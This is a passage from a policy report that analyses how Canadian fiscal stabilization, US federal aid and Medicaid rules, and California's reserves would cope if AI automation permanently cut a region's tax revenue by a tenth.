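Alberta received about the same amount for 2016-17, bringing its total for the two years to about 500 million dollars. Its finance minister, Travis Toews, later told My Grande Prairie Now, a local news site, that without the limit the province would have been eligible for about 2.9 billion dollars over the two years.

The second slump came with the pandemic. Alberta's economy shrank by 8.2 per cent in 2020, and the province ended fiscal year 2020-21 with a 17 billion dollar deficit, as CTV News' *Final figures from 2020-21 show Alberta with $17B deficit* reported. The Government of Canada's *Fiscal Stabilization* (2023) lists a payment of 576.5 million dollars for that year, dated 6 April 2023, although the final calculation had been due by the end of 2022.

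| Alberta's claim | 2015-16 | 2020-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in revenue (billion dollars) | 7 | about 7.5 (forecast) |
| Limit per resident (dollars) | 60 | 169 |
| Payment (million dollars) | 251 | 577 |
| Share of the fall replaced | just under 4% | about 8% |
| Time from the start of the year | 11 months, to the announced advance | 36 months, to the payment |

In late 2020, the economist Trevor Tombe forecast in the magazine Policy Options that Alberta would lose 3.2 billion dollars of tax, liquor and gambling revenue and 4.3 billion of resource revenue in 2020-21. Part of the tax loss came from the province's own cut in corporate tax, which does not count toward a stabilization payment, so the share replaced is approximate.

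Alberta's payment for 2020-21 was below the new limit, which was nearly 750 million dollars for a province of about 4.4 million residents. The thresholds determined the payment, so abolishing the limit, one of the changes Alberta had campaigned for, would not have increased it.

The thresholds also kept other provinces from receiving payments. Tombe thought five or six provinces might qualify because of the pandemic, at a cost of roughly 6 billion dollars. In January 2021 the Parliamentary Budget Officer expected a cost of about 4.5 billion (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). But the federal transfer tables show a 2020-21 payment only to Alberta. Provincial revenues evidently held up better than forecasters had feared, and a fall of less than 5 per cent brings no payment.

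### The test shock in Ontario

Ontario has little resource revenue, so only the non-resource part of the formula matters. Tombe estimated that the raised limit equals about 2.5 per cent of the revenue the programme counts. If this still holds, a limit of 200 dollars per resident implies counted revenue of about 8,000 dollars per resident, or about 128 billion dollars for Ontario's 16 million people.

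| Billion dollars | Ontario |
|---|---|
| Counted revenue before the loss | 128.0 |
| Loss of a tenth | 12.8 |
| First 5 per cent, which Ontario bears | 6.4 |
| Loss beyond the threshold | 6.4 |
| Most that Ottawa can pay (200 dollars per resident) | 3.2 |
| Left uncovered | 9.6 |

Ottawa would replace 25 per cent of the first year's loss, or half without the limit. The 25 per cent figure would be lower if Ontario collected more per head than the national average, as its stronger tax base suggests it does.

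A simulation by MacPhee and Perrault gave a somewhat lower figure. They used past swings in provincial economies and prices to generate thousands of possible outcomes for the fiscal year 2025-26, then applied the programme's rules to each one. When Ontario's total revenue fell by more than 5 per cent, the programme replaced 19 per cent of the loss on average. The average for Alberta was 10 per cent, up from 4 per cent under the old limit, and for Newfoundland and Labrador it was 4 per cent. Ontario had a 4 per cent chance of receiving any payment in the year, but that estimate is based on past recessions and oil slumps, so it is a poor guide to how often AI might cause a loss.

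Ottawa could also lend Ontario the 3.2 billion dollars by which the formula amount exceeds the limit. Ontario would then have to repay 640 million a year for five years out of revenue that had not recovered.

Because Ottawa pays, Ontario's protection, unlike Hesse's in Germany, does not depend on other regions avoiding the same loss. If all ten provinces lost a tenth of their counted revenue, Ontario would still receive 3.2 billion dollars. Ottawa would owe about 8.4 billion dollars in total while its own income tax receipts were also falling.

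### One payment for a permanent loss

Alberta could hope for the price of oil to recover, but the test shock is permanent, and Fiscal Stabilization compares a province's revenue only with the previous year's. In year 0 Ontario's revenue falls from 128 billion dollars to 115 billion. In year 1 it is 115 billion again, so Ontario cannot make a new claim, although it still has 12.8 billion less to spend than before the shock. Over six years it would lose 77 billion dollars of counted revenue and get back 3.2 billion, or 4 per cent. Equalization would begin to respond only in year 2, so Ontario would get no new help from either programme in year 1.

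The result also depends on how fast the loss happens and what the rest of the economy is doing.

| How Ontario loses a tenth | Largest yearly fall | Total payment (billion dollars) | Share of one year's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one year, other revenue flat | 10% | 3.2 | 25% |
| All in one year, other growth of 4% | 6.4% | 1.8 | 13% |
| In two equal steps | 5.3% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| In five equal steps | 2.2% | 0 | 0% |

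In the second row, revenue falls to 120 billion dollars, when ordinary growth would have raised it to 133 billion. The formula compares the 120 billion with last year's 128 billion, so it counts only 8 billion of the 13 billion dollar loss.

An abrupt loss can produce the result in the third row, as can a gradual one. If Ontario's law firms and banks cut their staff halfway through a year, that year's revenue falls by only half the eventual amount, and the other half of the fall comes the year after. Ontario then bears the first 5 per cent drop in revenue twice. If the same job losses came at the start of the year, Ontario would receive ten times as much in stabilization payments.

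Fiscal Stabilization pays nothing for a gradual decline in revenue. If firms stopped replacing staff who left, as in the earlier example of a graduate hiring freeze, revenue would shrink by at most a few per cent a year, and ordinary growth would offset much of that.

The provinces that lose Equalization money when Ontario qualifies would probably get nothing from Fiscal Stabilization. A cut in Quebec's Equalization payment counts as a fall in its ordinary revenue, but Quebec's 5.7 billion dollar loss would be spread over three years, and the largest yearly drop, 2.8 billion dollars, is only about 3 per cent of its counted revenue.

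### Proposals for reform

In September 2020 all the provincial premiers asked Ottawa to abolish the limit and lower the thresholds to 3 per cent for ordinary revenue and 40 per cent for resource revenue. They also wanted the changes to apply retroactively to the oil slump of 2015. Two months later Ottawa raised the limit but left the thresholds unchanged. Alberta's premier, Jason Kenney, called this a "slap in the face". Newfoundland and Labrador's finance minister, Siobhan Coady, complained that the change offered her province no meaningful new support, according to Atlantic Business Magazine.

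Under the premiers' rules, Ontario would receive 9 billion dollars after the test shock, or 70 per cent of the first year's loss. It would still receive only one payment, and would still receive nothing if the loss were spread evenly over five years.

A limit on payments protects the federal budget. MacPhee and Perrault note that insurers commonly cap their payouts to make costs predictable. In the year they simulated, Ottawa could have owed all provinces together at most 7.6 billion dollars under the current rules. Generous cover could also encourage provinces to take risks. Tombe argues that Alberta's revenue is volatile "largely by choice" because the province relies on oil and refuses to adopt a broad sales tax. If other Canadians paid for the bad years, Alberta would have less reason to change.

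This argument applies less well to AI, because Ontario did not choose to have its professional work automated. It does decide, however, how much of its revenue comes from taxing high salaries.

Tombe's *An (Overdue) Review of Canada’s Fiscal Stabilization Program* (2020) recommended abolishing the limit and considering deeper changes, such as basing payments on falls in fiscal capacity. According to IRPP's *Canada’s Outdated Fiscal Stabilization Program Needs Fundamental Reform*, this would give richer provinces some of the protection against shocks that Equalization gives poorer ones. British Columbia would gain from the change.

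Tombe also suggested paying a province when its economy shrinks, whatever happens to its revenue. This would be simpler, since economic statistics need no correction for tax changes, and it would have suited Alberta in 2015. But it could fail badly if AI let Ontario's firms produce as much as before with fewer lawyers and analysts. The province's GDP would hold up while its income tax revenue fell, so Ottawa would pay it nothing.

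## United States: state budgets after 2008 without equalisation

The United States has no equalisation programme and no equivalent of Canada's Fiscal Stabilization, and Congress ended its last general grants, called revenue sharing, in 1986. Only one standing federal formula favours poorer states, and if a high-income state lost a tenth of its tax revenue, that formula would replace less than half a per cent of the loss. A state in trouble can draw on its own savings and any emergency aid Congress approves. Nearly every state also has to balance its budget.

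After 2008 the states together lost slightly more than a tenth of their tax revenue, so the crisis shows roughly what the test shock would do without equalisation. The main difference is that the crisis hit almost every state at once.

### The fall in revenue

Sales taxes fell first, but income taxes fell further. In the second quarter of 2009, state tax receipts were 17 per cent lower than a year earlier and personal income tax receipts were 27 per cent lower, according to Brookings' *State and Local Budgets and the Great Recession*. The decline was smaller over whole fiscal years, which in most states run from July to June. *States Continue to Feel Recession's Impact* (McNichol, Oliff and Johnson, 2010) puts it at 8.4 per cent in 2009 and a further 3.1 per cent in 2010, or 11 per cent in total.

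Spending needs did not fall with revenue. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *The Long Road to State Fiscal Recovery* notes that recessions typically raise demand for higher education and for Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. In 2012 the states expected to teach 540,000 more schoolchildren than before the recession.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group that argues for more federal aid, calculated in *Out of Balance* that state budget gaps totalled 595 billion dollars over the fiscal years 2008 to 2012. A budget gap here is the difference between a state's revenue and the cost of keeping its services at their 2008 level, so the total includes rising costs as well as lost taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Fiscal Conditions and COVID-19* looked only at revenue and found that the states had collected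 520 billion dollars less than their earlier trend implied. Each total amounts to most of a year's general spending by all fifty states combined.

The size of budget gaps varied widely between states. In fiscal year 2011 the gap was 54.5 per cent of the general fund in Nevada, 40.2 per cent in Illinois and 38.2 per cent in New Jersey. The general fund is the part of the budget that a state pays for from its own taxes. North Dakota and Montana reported no gap in any year, according to CBPP's *States Continue to Feel Recession's Impact*. Germany's equalisation formula would have passed part of Nevada's loss to states like North Dakota, but without such a formula Nevada had to close its gap itself or wait for Congress.

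### How the states closed their gaps

The states first drew on their rainy-day funds, which are reserves saved in good years for use when revenue falls. They had prepared fairly well by rebuilding their reserves after the 2001 recession. By 2006 these funds and other unspent money came to 69 billion dollars, or 11.5 per cent of budgets. But the reserves covered only 9 per cent of what the states needed over the five years, and most of that money was gone by mid-2009.

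| Fiscal year | Spending cuts (billion dollars) | Tax and fee increases (billion dollars) | Reserves used (billion dollars) | Share of gaps closed by federal aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 30 | few | 23 | 28% |
| 2010 | over 60 | 36 | 4 | 35% |
| 2011 | about 59 | 28 | few left | 39% |
| 2012 | 135 | 21 | 6 | almost none |

Over the whole period, spending cuts made up 45 per cent of the measures and tax and fee increases 15.5 per cent. Another 7 per cent came from one-off measures, such as selling state buildings or moving a payment into the next fiscal year. Washington State cut school funding by 1,100 dollars per pupil. Arizona closed part of its Medicaid programme to new enrolment, which kept out an estimated 100,000 people, and halved its support per university student. Florida's universities raised tuition by 52 per cent in three years.

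Raising taxes was easier early on. In 2008 and 2009, 33 states changed their taxes, mostly temporarily, to bring in an extra 31.7 billion dollars a year. By 2011 only a handful of states passed large increases.

Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act in February 2009, fourteen months after the recession began. The act included 135 to 140 billion dollars to help states maintain their services, mostly through Medicaid and education grants, and an extension in August 2010 raised the total to about 156 billion. States where unemployment had risen sharply received extra Medicaid money, but Congress distributed the education grants by population. The aid covered about a quarter of the states' needs.

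Nearly all of the federal aid ended in June 2011. State revenue was still 5.5 per cent below its pre-recession level in early 2012, and the states' spending cuts more than doubled in the first year without the aid. CBPP attributes the larger cuts to the end of federal money and the exhaustion of reserves. The 2010 elections also played a part, because they brought in new leaders in many states who were less willing to raise taxes.

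State and local governments cut 641,000 jobs between August 2008 and the spring of 2012. In earlier recoveries they had usually helped the economy grow, but *State and Local Governments in Economic Recoveries* (Harris and Shadunsky, 2013) found that this time they were still holding it back three years after the recession's low point, which had never happened before.

### What federal aid achieved

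It is hard to tell how many jobs the aid saved, because the federal government gave more to states in deeper trouble. A simple comparison would show that states with more aid lost more jobs. In a 2012 study, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and three other economists avoided this problem by using each state's Medicaid spending before the recession. States that already spent more on Medicaid gained more from a higher federal share, and their earlier spending had little to do with how badly the recession would hit them. This let the economists isolate the part of the aid that did not depend on the state's economy.

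The study found that an extra 100,000 dollars of aid created 3.8 job-years (a job-year is one job for one year), 3.2 of them outside government, health and education. That is about 26,000 dollars per job-year. CBPP uses a much more cautious rule of thumb, that a dollar of state cuts removes a dollar from the economy, which works out at about 150,000 dollars per job. Because the study compares states with one another, its estimate excludes any jobs the country as a whole may have lost because of the federal borrowing.

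### Late in 2003, generous in 2021

Congress has treated each of the last three recessions differently. In the 2001 recession, state tax revenue fell by 4.5 per cent, according to *Sharp Turn in Federal Policy Brings Significant Risks for State Tax Revenues* (Davis, 2025). Congress did not help until May 2003, eighteen months after the recession ended. It then approved 20 billion dollars, half through Medicaid and half as grants that states could use fairly freely.

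In 2020 Congress acted within weeks. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research records that a law of 18 March raised the federal share of Medicaid by 6.2 percentage points. The increase lasted in full until early 2023 and ended that December. Another law in March 2020 gave state, local and tribal governments 150 billion dollars, and a third gave them 350 billion in March 2021.

| Recession | Fall in state tax revenue | Main federal aid | Time from start of recession to first aid |
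|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.5% | 20 billion dollars | 26 months |
| 2007–2009 | 11% | 156 billion dollars | 14 months |
| 2020 | much smaller than forecast | 500 billion dollars, including local governments, plus the higher Medicaid share | 1 month |

Early in the pandemic, the Federation of Tax Administrators projected that the states would soon lose $152 billion of revenue. Nineteen states cut their budgets in the middle of fiscal year 2020. But revenue then recovered, and the spring *Fiscal Survey of States* (White, 2026), from the National Association of State Budget Officers (NASBO), reports that it grew faster in fiscal years 2021 and 2022 than ever recorded. Much of the federal money therefore reached states that no longer had a budget gap.

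Jeffrey Clemens, Philip Hoxie and Stan Veuger estimated in 2022 that the federal government spent 855,000 dollars on this aid for each state or local government job-year it preserved. Small states received more money per head because they have as many senators as large ones, so the economists compared states that got more aid for this reason with states that got less. Their estimate is about thirty times the cost found for 2009, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one counts only government jobs. The main reason for the difference is probably that states would otherwise have had to cut spending in 2009, while in 2021 they could save the money.

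All three relief laws responded to national crises. Congress passed no comparable relief for North Dakota when its tax base shrank in the oil slump after 2014. A region that lost its professional work while the rest of the country prospered would be closer to North Dakota's position than to Nevada's.

### The Medicaid formula

One federal programme does pay poorer states more by a standing formula. The states run Medicaid, which covers about 70 million people, and the federal government pays a share of the cost. Except in special cases, that share follows the formula in MACPAC's *Federal Medical Assistance Percentages and Enhanced Federal Medical Assistance Percentages by State* (2026), published by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid:

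federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per head ÷ national income per head)²

The federal share of a state's Medicaid costs ranges from 50 to 83 per cent, and a state with average income gets 55 per cent. According to MACPAC's *Medicaid Financing* (2025), relative income is meant to represent a state's ability to pay, so it serves the same purpose as fiscal capacity in an equalisation formula.

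The Medicaid formula squares a state's relative income, so the state's part of the bill falls sharply when its income does. If a state's income per head falls by a tenth while national income stays the same, its part of the bill falls by 19 per cent, because the square of 0.9 is 0.81. Medicaid takes about a fifth of states' general spending. If a state spends a fifth of its tax revenue on Medicaid and loses a tenth of that revenue along with its income, the formula reduces its bill by 3.8 per cent of revenue, or 38 per cent of the loss. That is close to the 42 per cent that Ontario would get from Equalization.

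High-income states do not get this protection, because of the 50 per cent floor. A state reaches the floor when its income is 5.4 per cent above the average. The formula alone would give a state 17 per cent above the average only 38 per cent, so the floor already adds 12 percentage points. If that state lost a tenth of its income, it would be 5.3 per cent above the average, and its rate would barely rise above 50 per cent.

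| State's income per head before the loss, national average = 100 | Federal share before | Federal share after losing a tenth of income | Fall in the state's part of the bill | Share of lost revenue replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78.0% | 82.1% | 19% | 38% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 63.6% | 19% | 38% |
| 117 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 130 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

For a state with 50 billion dollars of tax revenue, the 0.4 per cent in the third row would mean about 20 million dollars a year against a loss of 5 billion. Even this is too high, because the state's own loss lowers the national average a little. A state with more than about 1 per cent of the country's population would lower the average by enough to stay at the floor and gain nothing.

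The figures for the poorer states are rough. They assume that income and revenue fall by the same proportion and that Medicaid enrolment does not rise, although job losses would raise it. They also leave out adults who qualify under the 2010 health care law's expansion of Medicaid, for whom the federal government pays 90 per cent of costs in every state.

The formula also responds slowly. It averages three years of income, and the data are several years old by the time a rate takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid's Federal Medical Assistance Percentage (FMAP)*. The rates for federal fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, use incomes from 2022 to 2024, according to the Iowa Legislature's Fiscal Services Division's *FY 2027 Federal Medical Assistance Percentage (FMAP) Rate* (2025). A loss of income in 2026 would therefore count for a third from October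 2028 and in full only from October 2030. An average state would recover about 13 per cent of its lost revenue in the year from October 2028 and 26 per cent in the following year.

Connecticut, which has many finance and insurance jobs, will again receive the 50 per cent floor in 2027, according to Inside Investigator's *CT Medicaid reimbursement to remain low through FY 2027*. In fiscal year 2011, its budget gap was 28.8 per cent of the general fund, but the formula alone would have given it no extra help, so it relied on the temporary increase that Congress had voted.

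### Reserves and budgets in late 2026

American states have much larger reserves than they had in 2008. Their rainy-day funds held 191 billion dollars at the end of fiscal year 2025, more than twice as much as in 2019. Davis estimates that a revenue fall like the one in 2001 would now cost the states 64 billion dollars a year, and one like the fall after 2007 would cost 158 billion. On paper, the reserves would cover even the larger loss for more than a year.

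But each state has only its own fund, and the funds differ widely in size. In 2012 two states, Alaska and Texas, held almost half of all reserves. In the spring of 2026, rainy-day funds were expected to end the year above 10 per cent of annual spending in 32 states, and above 20 per cent in nine of these.

The median state could run for 47.9 days on its rainy day fund alone at the end of fiscal year 2026, down from 49.1 days a year earlier and 54.5 days in 2024, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fiscal 50*. This is the first time since at least 2000 that the figure has fallen two years in a row without a recession.

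A fund worth 47.9 days of spending holds about 13 per cent of a year's spending. Under the test shock, a permanent loss of a tenth of revenue, a state could use the fund to maintain its spending for about sixteen months, but would then have to cut by the full loss at once. Alternatively, it could cut spending by a third of the loss in the first year, two thirds in the second and the full loss in the third. The fund would cover the remaining gap in the first two years, which would use about 10 per cent of a year's spending and leave too little to do the same again.

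States are already using these funds although the economy is growing. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), citing an analysis by the rating agency S&P, reports that 16 states planned withdrawals in their budgets for fiscal year 2027, an unusually high number outside a downturn. Before governors proposed their budgets, 13 states projected budget gaps for 2027 totalling 26.3 billion dollars, and eight projected gaps totalling 53.4 billion for 2028. These totals are only a rough guide because states define gaps differently and revise their estimates often.

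Enacted state budgets for fiscal year 2027 hold general spending almost flat, though current revenue is not the main problem. The autumn edition of NASBO's *Fiscal Survey of States* (2026) finds that 2026 receipts beat the original estimates in most states, and that 2027 receipts were on or above target in most states when officials responded between August and October. States have fewer surpluses left to spend, and many have cut taxes. Between 2021 and 2025, 26 states lowered income tax rates, 21 of them more than once.

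The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, is adding to the pressure by moving several costs to the states. CBPP's *Sound State Revenue Choices Essential to Counteract Harmful Policies and Build Forward* describes these costs.

| Change in the 2025 law | What states pay or lose |
|---|---|
| Food aid benefits, from October 2027 | Most states pay 5 to 15 per cent; until then the federal government pays all |
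| Running the food aid programme | States' share rises from 50 to 75 per cent |
| Taxes on hospitals and other health providers, which help states pay for Medicaid | States may not add or raise them, and 41 have to reduce some of them |
| Work requirement for many Medicaid recipients | States pay for staff and computer systems to check it |

Massachusetts would owe about 390 million dollars a year if it had to pay 15 per cent of food aid benefits. Oregon expects the limits on provider taxes to cost it about 300 million dollars a year at first and 850 million a year from 2030. States whose tax codes automatically follow the federal one also lose income tax revenue. New York projects that the law's tax changes and cuts to health and food aid will raise state costs by 3.4 billion dollars in fiscal year 2027, according to *Slowdown Season* by Dadayan and Schwabish.

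The change to food aid matters most for a regional collapse. When people lose their jobs, more qualify for food aid, and until now the federal government has paid for all of the extra benefits. This worked as a small automatic transfer to regions in trouble. From October 2027, states will pay part of the extra cost. Each state's share will depend on its rate of payment errors, so a state with a shrinking tax base will pay the same percentage as a booming one with the same error rate. State and local officials from both parties have asked Congress to delay the change.

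### Proposals for automatic aid

Because federal aid came late in 2003 and was excessive in 2021, many economists have proposed a formula that would start and stop aid automatically. Most proposals work through Medicaid, because the federal government already pays every state through it each quarter.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew up one version in 2011. Extra aid would begin once the share of people in work had seen a sustained fall in 26 states. Each state's amount would depend on how far its unemployment had risen and its total wages had fallen. In 2019 the economists Matthew Fiedler, Jason Furman and Wilson Powell proposed a version without the national trigger. The federal share would rise whenever a state's unemployment rate passed a threshold based on its past rates, and would rise further if unemployment kept rising.

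This could help a high-income state considerably. Suppose each point of unemployment above the threshold added 4 points to the federal share of Medicaid spending. If the state with 50 billion dollars of revenue spent 10 billion of it on Medicaid and the federal government matched that, unemployment 3 points above the threshold would bring in another 2.4 billion dollars a year. That is nearly half of the 5 billion lost in the test shock, and it would arrive within months. The 50 per cent floor would no longer prevent help, because the increase would be added to it.

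Critics object that states would save less if they expected federal money in every recession, and that states with volatile taxes would gain at the expense of careful ones. The federal government would also take on an open-ended cost when its own receipts were falling. The tax cuts since 2021 lend some support to the objection about saving, because many states permanently cut their revenue while federal aid was filling their reserves. But states already expect rescue in a severe recession because they have received it three times, and a rule would at least tell them how much to expect. Congress could also keep the present arrangement and act quickly, as it did in 2020, but nothing requires it to do so.

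An alternative is to tie the end of emergency aid to the state of the economy. CBPP argued in 2012 that Congress should have extended the Medicaid money as long as state budgets were in trouble, which would have avoided much of the jump in spending cuts that year.

These proposals fit recessions better than a lasting loss of professional work. The 2011 formula requires 26 states to be losing jobs, so it would pay nothing if AI hit New York, Connecticut and Massachusetts while the other 47 states did well. The 2019 version would start to pay, but unemployment can return to normal while a state's revenue stays low. Lawyers who lost 200,000-dollar salaries and found work at 80,000 would no longer count as unemployed, and the extra federal money would stop while the state still collected less than half of the income tax they used to pay.

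## California: a budget that rests on a few high earners

California is the closest real example of a region whose public services depend on highly paid technology and professional work. The state expects to collect 145.6 billion dollars of income tax in fiscal year 2026-27, which is 63 per cent of the tax revenue for its General Fund, or main budget. These figures come from *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the state's finances.

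The richest 1 per cent of Californians pay nearly half of that income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). They therefore pay about 30 per cent of the state's general taxes. If they paid a third less and nothing else changed, California would lose a tenth of its tax revenue, which is the test shock.

### Why the income tax swings

California's income tax rates start at 1 per cent and reach 13.3 per cent on income above a million dollars. Voters approved the highest rates as a temporary measure in 2012 and made them permanent in November 2026 (Yu 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). On the same day they rejected a tax on billionaires' assets (Hwang, Yu and Kuang 2026, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*).

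The state taxes capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares or other assets, at the same rates as wages. These gains swing much more than share prices do. If an investor bought a share at 50 dollars and its price falls from 100 to 75, the price has dropped by a quarter but her taxable gain has halved. She may also wait for a better price, and then the state collects no tax on the gain that year.

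Technology companies also pay many employees partly in shares, which the state taxes as wages when the employee takes full ownership of them. Suppose an engineer earns a salary of 200,000 dollars and receives shares worth another 200,000 a year. If the share price halves, her taxable pay drops by 100,000 dollars. At a rate of 9.3 per cent, which applies to much of the income in this range, California loses 9,300 dollars a year, although she keeps her job and salary.

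### Two falls of a quarter

Technology shares began to collapse in March 2000. California's income tax still brought in about 45 billion dollars in fiscal year 2000-01, but only about 33 billion in 2001-02, a fall of 26 per cent. Receipts did not return to their 2000-01 level until 2005-06. A 25 per cent fall today would cost the state about 36 billion dollars a year, more than one and a half times the test shock.

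It happened again in 2022-23, when income tax receipts fell by about a quarter after share prices dropped. That drop was mild by historical standards (Legislative Analyst's Office, May 2026), but receipts were falling from an exceptional peak. The state's budget went from record surpluses to large and persistent deficits, according to the Office's *State Budget Condition*.

The state also learned of the second fall very late. After severe winter storms, the federal government and California postponed the April 2023 tax deadline for most Californians to October, and then to November. The legislature had to pass its budget in June without seeing the payments that usually show how the previous year went. When the money came in, months after the 2022-23 fiscal year had ended, receipts for that year were about $26 billion below the budget's estimate.

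Neither episode involved a permanent loss of professional work. Technology firms cut many jobs after 2000, but most of the lost tax had come from shares, and share prices eventually recovered.

### More revenue, fewer technology jobs

The AI boom has pushed California's revenue up again. The Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology companies, has risen more than 150 per cent since late 2022. Income tax receipts grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). The growth has come mostly from high earners, through investment gains and pay in shares.

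| Billion dollars | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 131.3 | 146.8 | +11.8% |
| Corporation tax | 41.8 | 43.7 | +4.6% |
| Sales tax | 33.6 | 34.6 | +3.0% |
| Three main taxes together | 206.7 | 225.1 | +8.9% |

Sales tax, which depends on what ordinary people spend, grew only a quarter as fast as income tax.

Chas Alamo, an analyst at the Legislative Analyst's Office, estimated how much of this comes from twelve large technology firms, including Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta, using their public accounts up to the middle of 2025. By his estimate, reported by the Californian news organisation CalMatters, tax on the shares these firms gave their employees made up about 10 per cent of all income tax withheld from pay in California in 2025, up from a little over 6 per cent three years earlier. Withholding leaves out the tax that investors pay on their own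 gains, so the boom's full contribution is larger. Alamo said the tax on employees' shares came from a relatively small number of people.

The San Francisco Bay Area lost jobs over roughly the same period. Between September 2024 and August 2025, employment there fell by 1.3 per cent in the information industry and by 1.5 per cent in professional and business services. In September 2025 California's unemployment rate was 5.6 per cent, the highest of any state.

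AI may explain only part of this. Salesforce and some other companies mentioned AI when they announced layoffs, but the Legislative Analyst's Office's November outlook, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), pointed to high borrowing costs and new tariffs, which would slow hiring with or without AI. Jobs and tax receipts moved in opposite directions, whatever the cause.

### Deficits during a boom

Higher revenue has not balanced the budget. Annual General Fund spending has grown from 146 billion dollars in 2019-20 to 248 billion in the governor's proposal for 2026-27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The office concluded that the state could not afford both its existing services and the programmes it had added. The constitution also commits part of any extra revenue to schools and reserves. AI shares had added about 11 billion dollars to revenue by November 2025, but these requirements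 absorbed almost all of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Stock Gains Boost California Revenue by $11 Billion* (2025).

The 2026-27 budget plans to spend 251.5 billion dollars. To balance it, the state used 14 billion dollars of savings, borrowing, new revenue and skipped reserve deposits. Even so, the governor's officials estimate that the year's revenue will fall 18.5 billion dollars short of spending. Money left over from 2025-26 fills the gap. By the end of the year, the state will also owe about 29 billion dollars for budget gaps it has postponed since 2023, for instance by paying schools late.

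The Legislative Analyst's Office published its newest outlook on 18 November 2026. If the stock market slows, the office expects a deficit of 2 billion dollars at the end of 2027-28 and about 15 billion a year from 2028-29. If share prices instead peak at the end of 2026 and collapse during 2027, the deficit would reach 35 billion a year by 2028-29, Yu reports. The crash would therefore add about 20 billion a year to the deficit. Revenue would fall by more than that, but the legal minimum for school funding would fall too, which would offset part of the loss.

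Other estimates show how uncertain the cost of a crash is. In January 2026 the state's finance director, Joe Stephenshaw, said a market fall of about 20 per cent could reduce revenue by up to 30 billion dollars over the budget period, according to Columbia Gorge News. In May the Legislative Analyst's Office thought a repeat of the bust after 2000 could leave a shortfall of 100 billion dollars.

The office has been too pessimistic before. In November 2025 it projected a deficit of about 18 billion dollars for 2026-27 because it had allowed for a fall in share prices. Two months later the governor's officials, whose forecasts do not allow for a downturn, put the gap at 3 billion. Share prices kept rising, and by May those officials had added another 16.5 billion dollars to their revenue forecast, according to the California Department of Finance's *May Revision*. But similar surges in 2000,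 2006 and 2021 each ended in a sharp reversal, and a warning a year early still gives the state time to save.

### The reserve rule

Since Proposition 2 passed in 2014, the state constitution has required California to save more in years when capital gains are high. The state sets aside 1.5 per cent of General Fund revenue every year, plus any tax on capital gains above 8 per cent of general tax revenue, minus the part of that excess owed to schools. Half of the total pays off debts, such as pension liabilities, and half goes into the rainy-day fund, officially the Budget Stabilization Account.

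Suppose general taxes bring in 200 billion dollars, including 24 billion from taxes on capital gains. The basic deposit is 3 billion. Capital gains revenue is 8 billion above the threshold of 16 billion, and about 40 per cent of that excess goes to schools, leaving 4.8 billion. Together with the basic deposit, that makes 7.8 billion, and half of it, 3.9 billion, goes into the fund.

One of the rule's two weak points is a cap, which stopped required deposits once the fund reached 10 per cent of general tax revenue. In November 2026 voters doubled the cap to 20 per cent, according to LAist's *Californians vote to grow the state’s savings amid AI-driven economic boom* (2026). The same measure requires larger deposits when capital gains are unusually high, starting in 2027-28. It also moves the end of the debt payments from 2030 to 2040.

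The state can also skip a deposit when the governor declares a budget emergency. It skipped 7 billion dollars of deposits for 2025-26, although income tax receipts grew by almost 12 per cent that year. In February the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) had advised against using reserves while revenue was growing strongly.

### The test shock in California

General taxes, including a small tax on insurers, should bring in about 231 billion dollars in 2026-27, so the test shock would cost 23.1 billion a year. The rainy-day fund should hold 15.1 billion at the end of that fiscal year, enough to cover about two thirds of one year's loss.

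| Reserve | Billion dollars | Months of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy-day fund | 15.1 | 8 |
| Rainy-day fund and operating reserve | 19.6 | 10 |
| Both, plus the reserve for schools | 28.8 | 15 |
| Rainy-day fund with the skipped deposits | 22.1 | 11 |
| Rainy-day fund at the old cap of 10% | 23.1 | 12 |
| Rainy-day fund at the new cap of 20% | 46.2 | 24 |

The last two rows follow from the definition of the test shock. Because the shock removes 10 per cent of tax revenue, a fund worth 10 per cent of tax revenue replaces the loss for exactly one year.

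However, the state could not spend the fund this quickly, because it may withdraw at most half in a single year unless it also drew on the fund the year before. Together with the operating reserve, this would give California 12 billion dollars in the first year, or 52 per cent of the loss, and 7.5 billion in the second, leaving nothing for the third.

The reserves would last longer if schools shared the loss. In most years, the constitution's guaranteed minimum for schools falls by about 40 cents for each dollar of lost revenue. Schools would then lose about 9.2 billion dollars a year, which their own reserve could cover for one year. The rest of the budget would lose 13.9 billion dollars a year, which the other two reserves would cover for 17 months.

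These calculations assume that the budget is otherwise balanced, but the governor's officials expect an operating deficit of 10.4 billion dollars in 2027-28 even without a shock. If the test shock came on top of that, the rainy-day fund and operating reserve would cover the combined shortfall for about seven months.

### Who gets to tax the gains

In the Alder example, revenue fell when wages became profits, because Alder taxed profits at half the rate. California's tax system can have the opposite effect. A single person earning 200,000 dollars there pays about 14,000 in state income tax, so 100 such employees pay about 1.4 million on 20 million of salaries. If their employer replaces them with AI and the 20 million goes instead to a few senior staff who already earn millions, the state taxes it at 13.3 per cent and collects about 2.7 million. The state loses some sales tax, because a few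 rich people spend a smaller share of their income than the 100 employees would, but total revenue probably still rises.

California's revenue can therefore rise while professional jobs disappear, as long as the people who gain live there and pay tax on their gains. Much of the gain currently comes from share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect AI companies to earn later. If the companies don't earn those profits, California could lose the tax revenue from shares without getting the jobs back.

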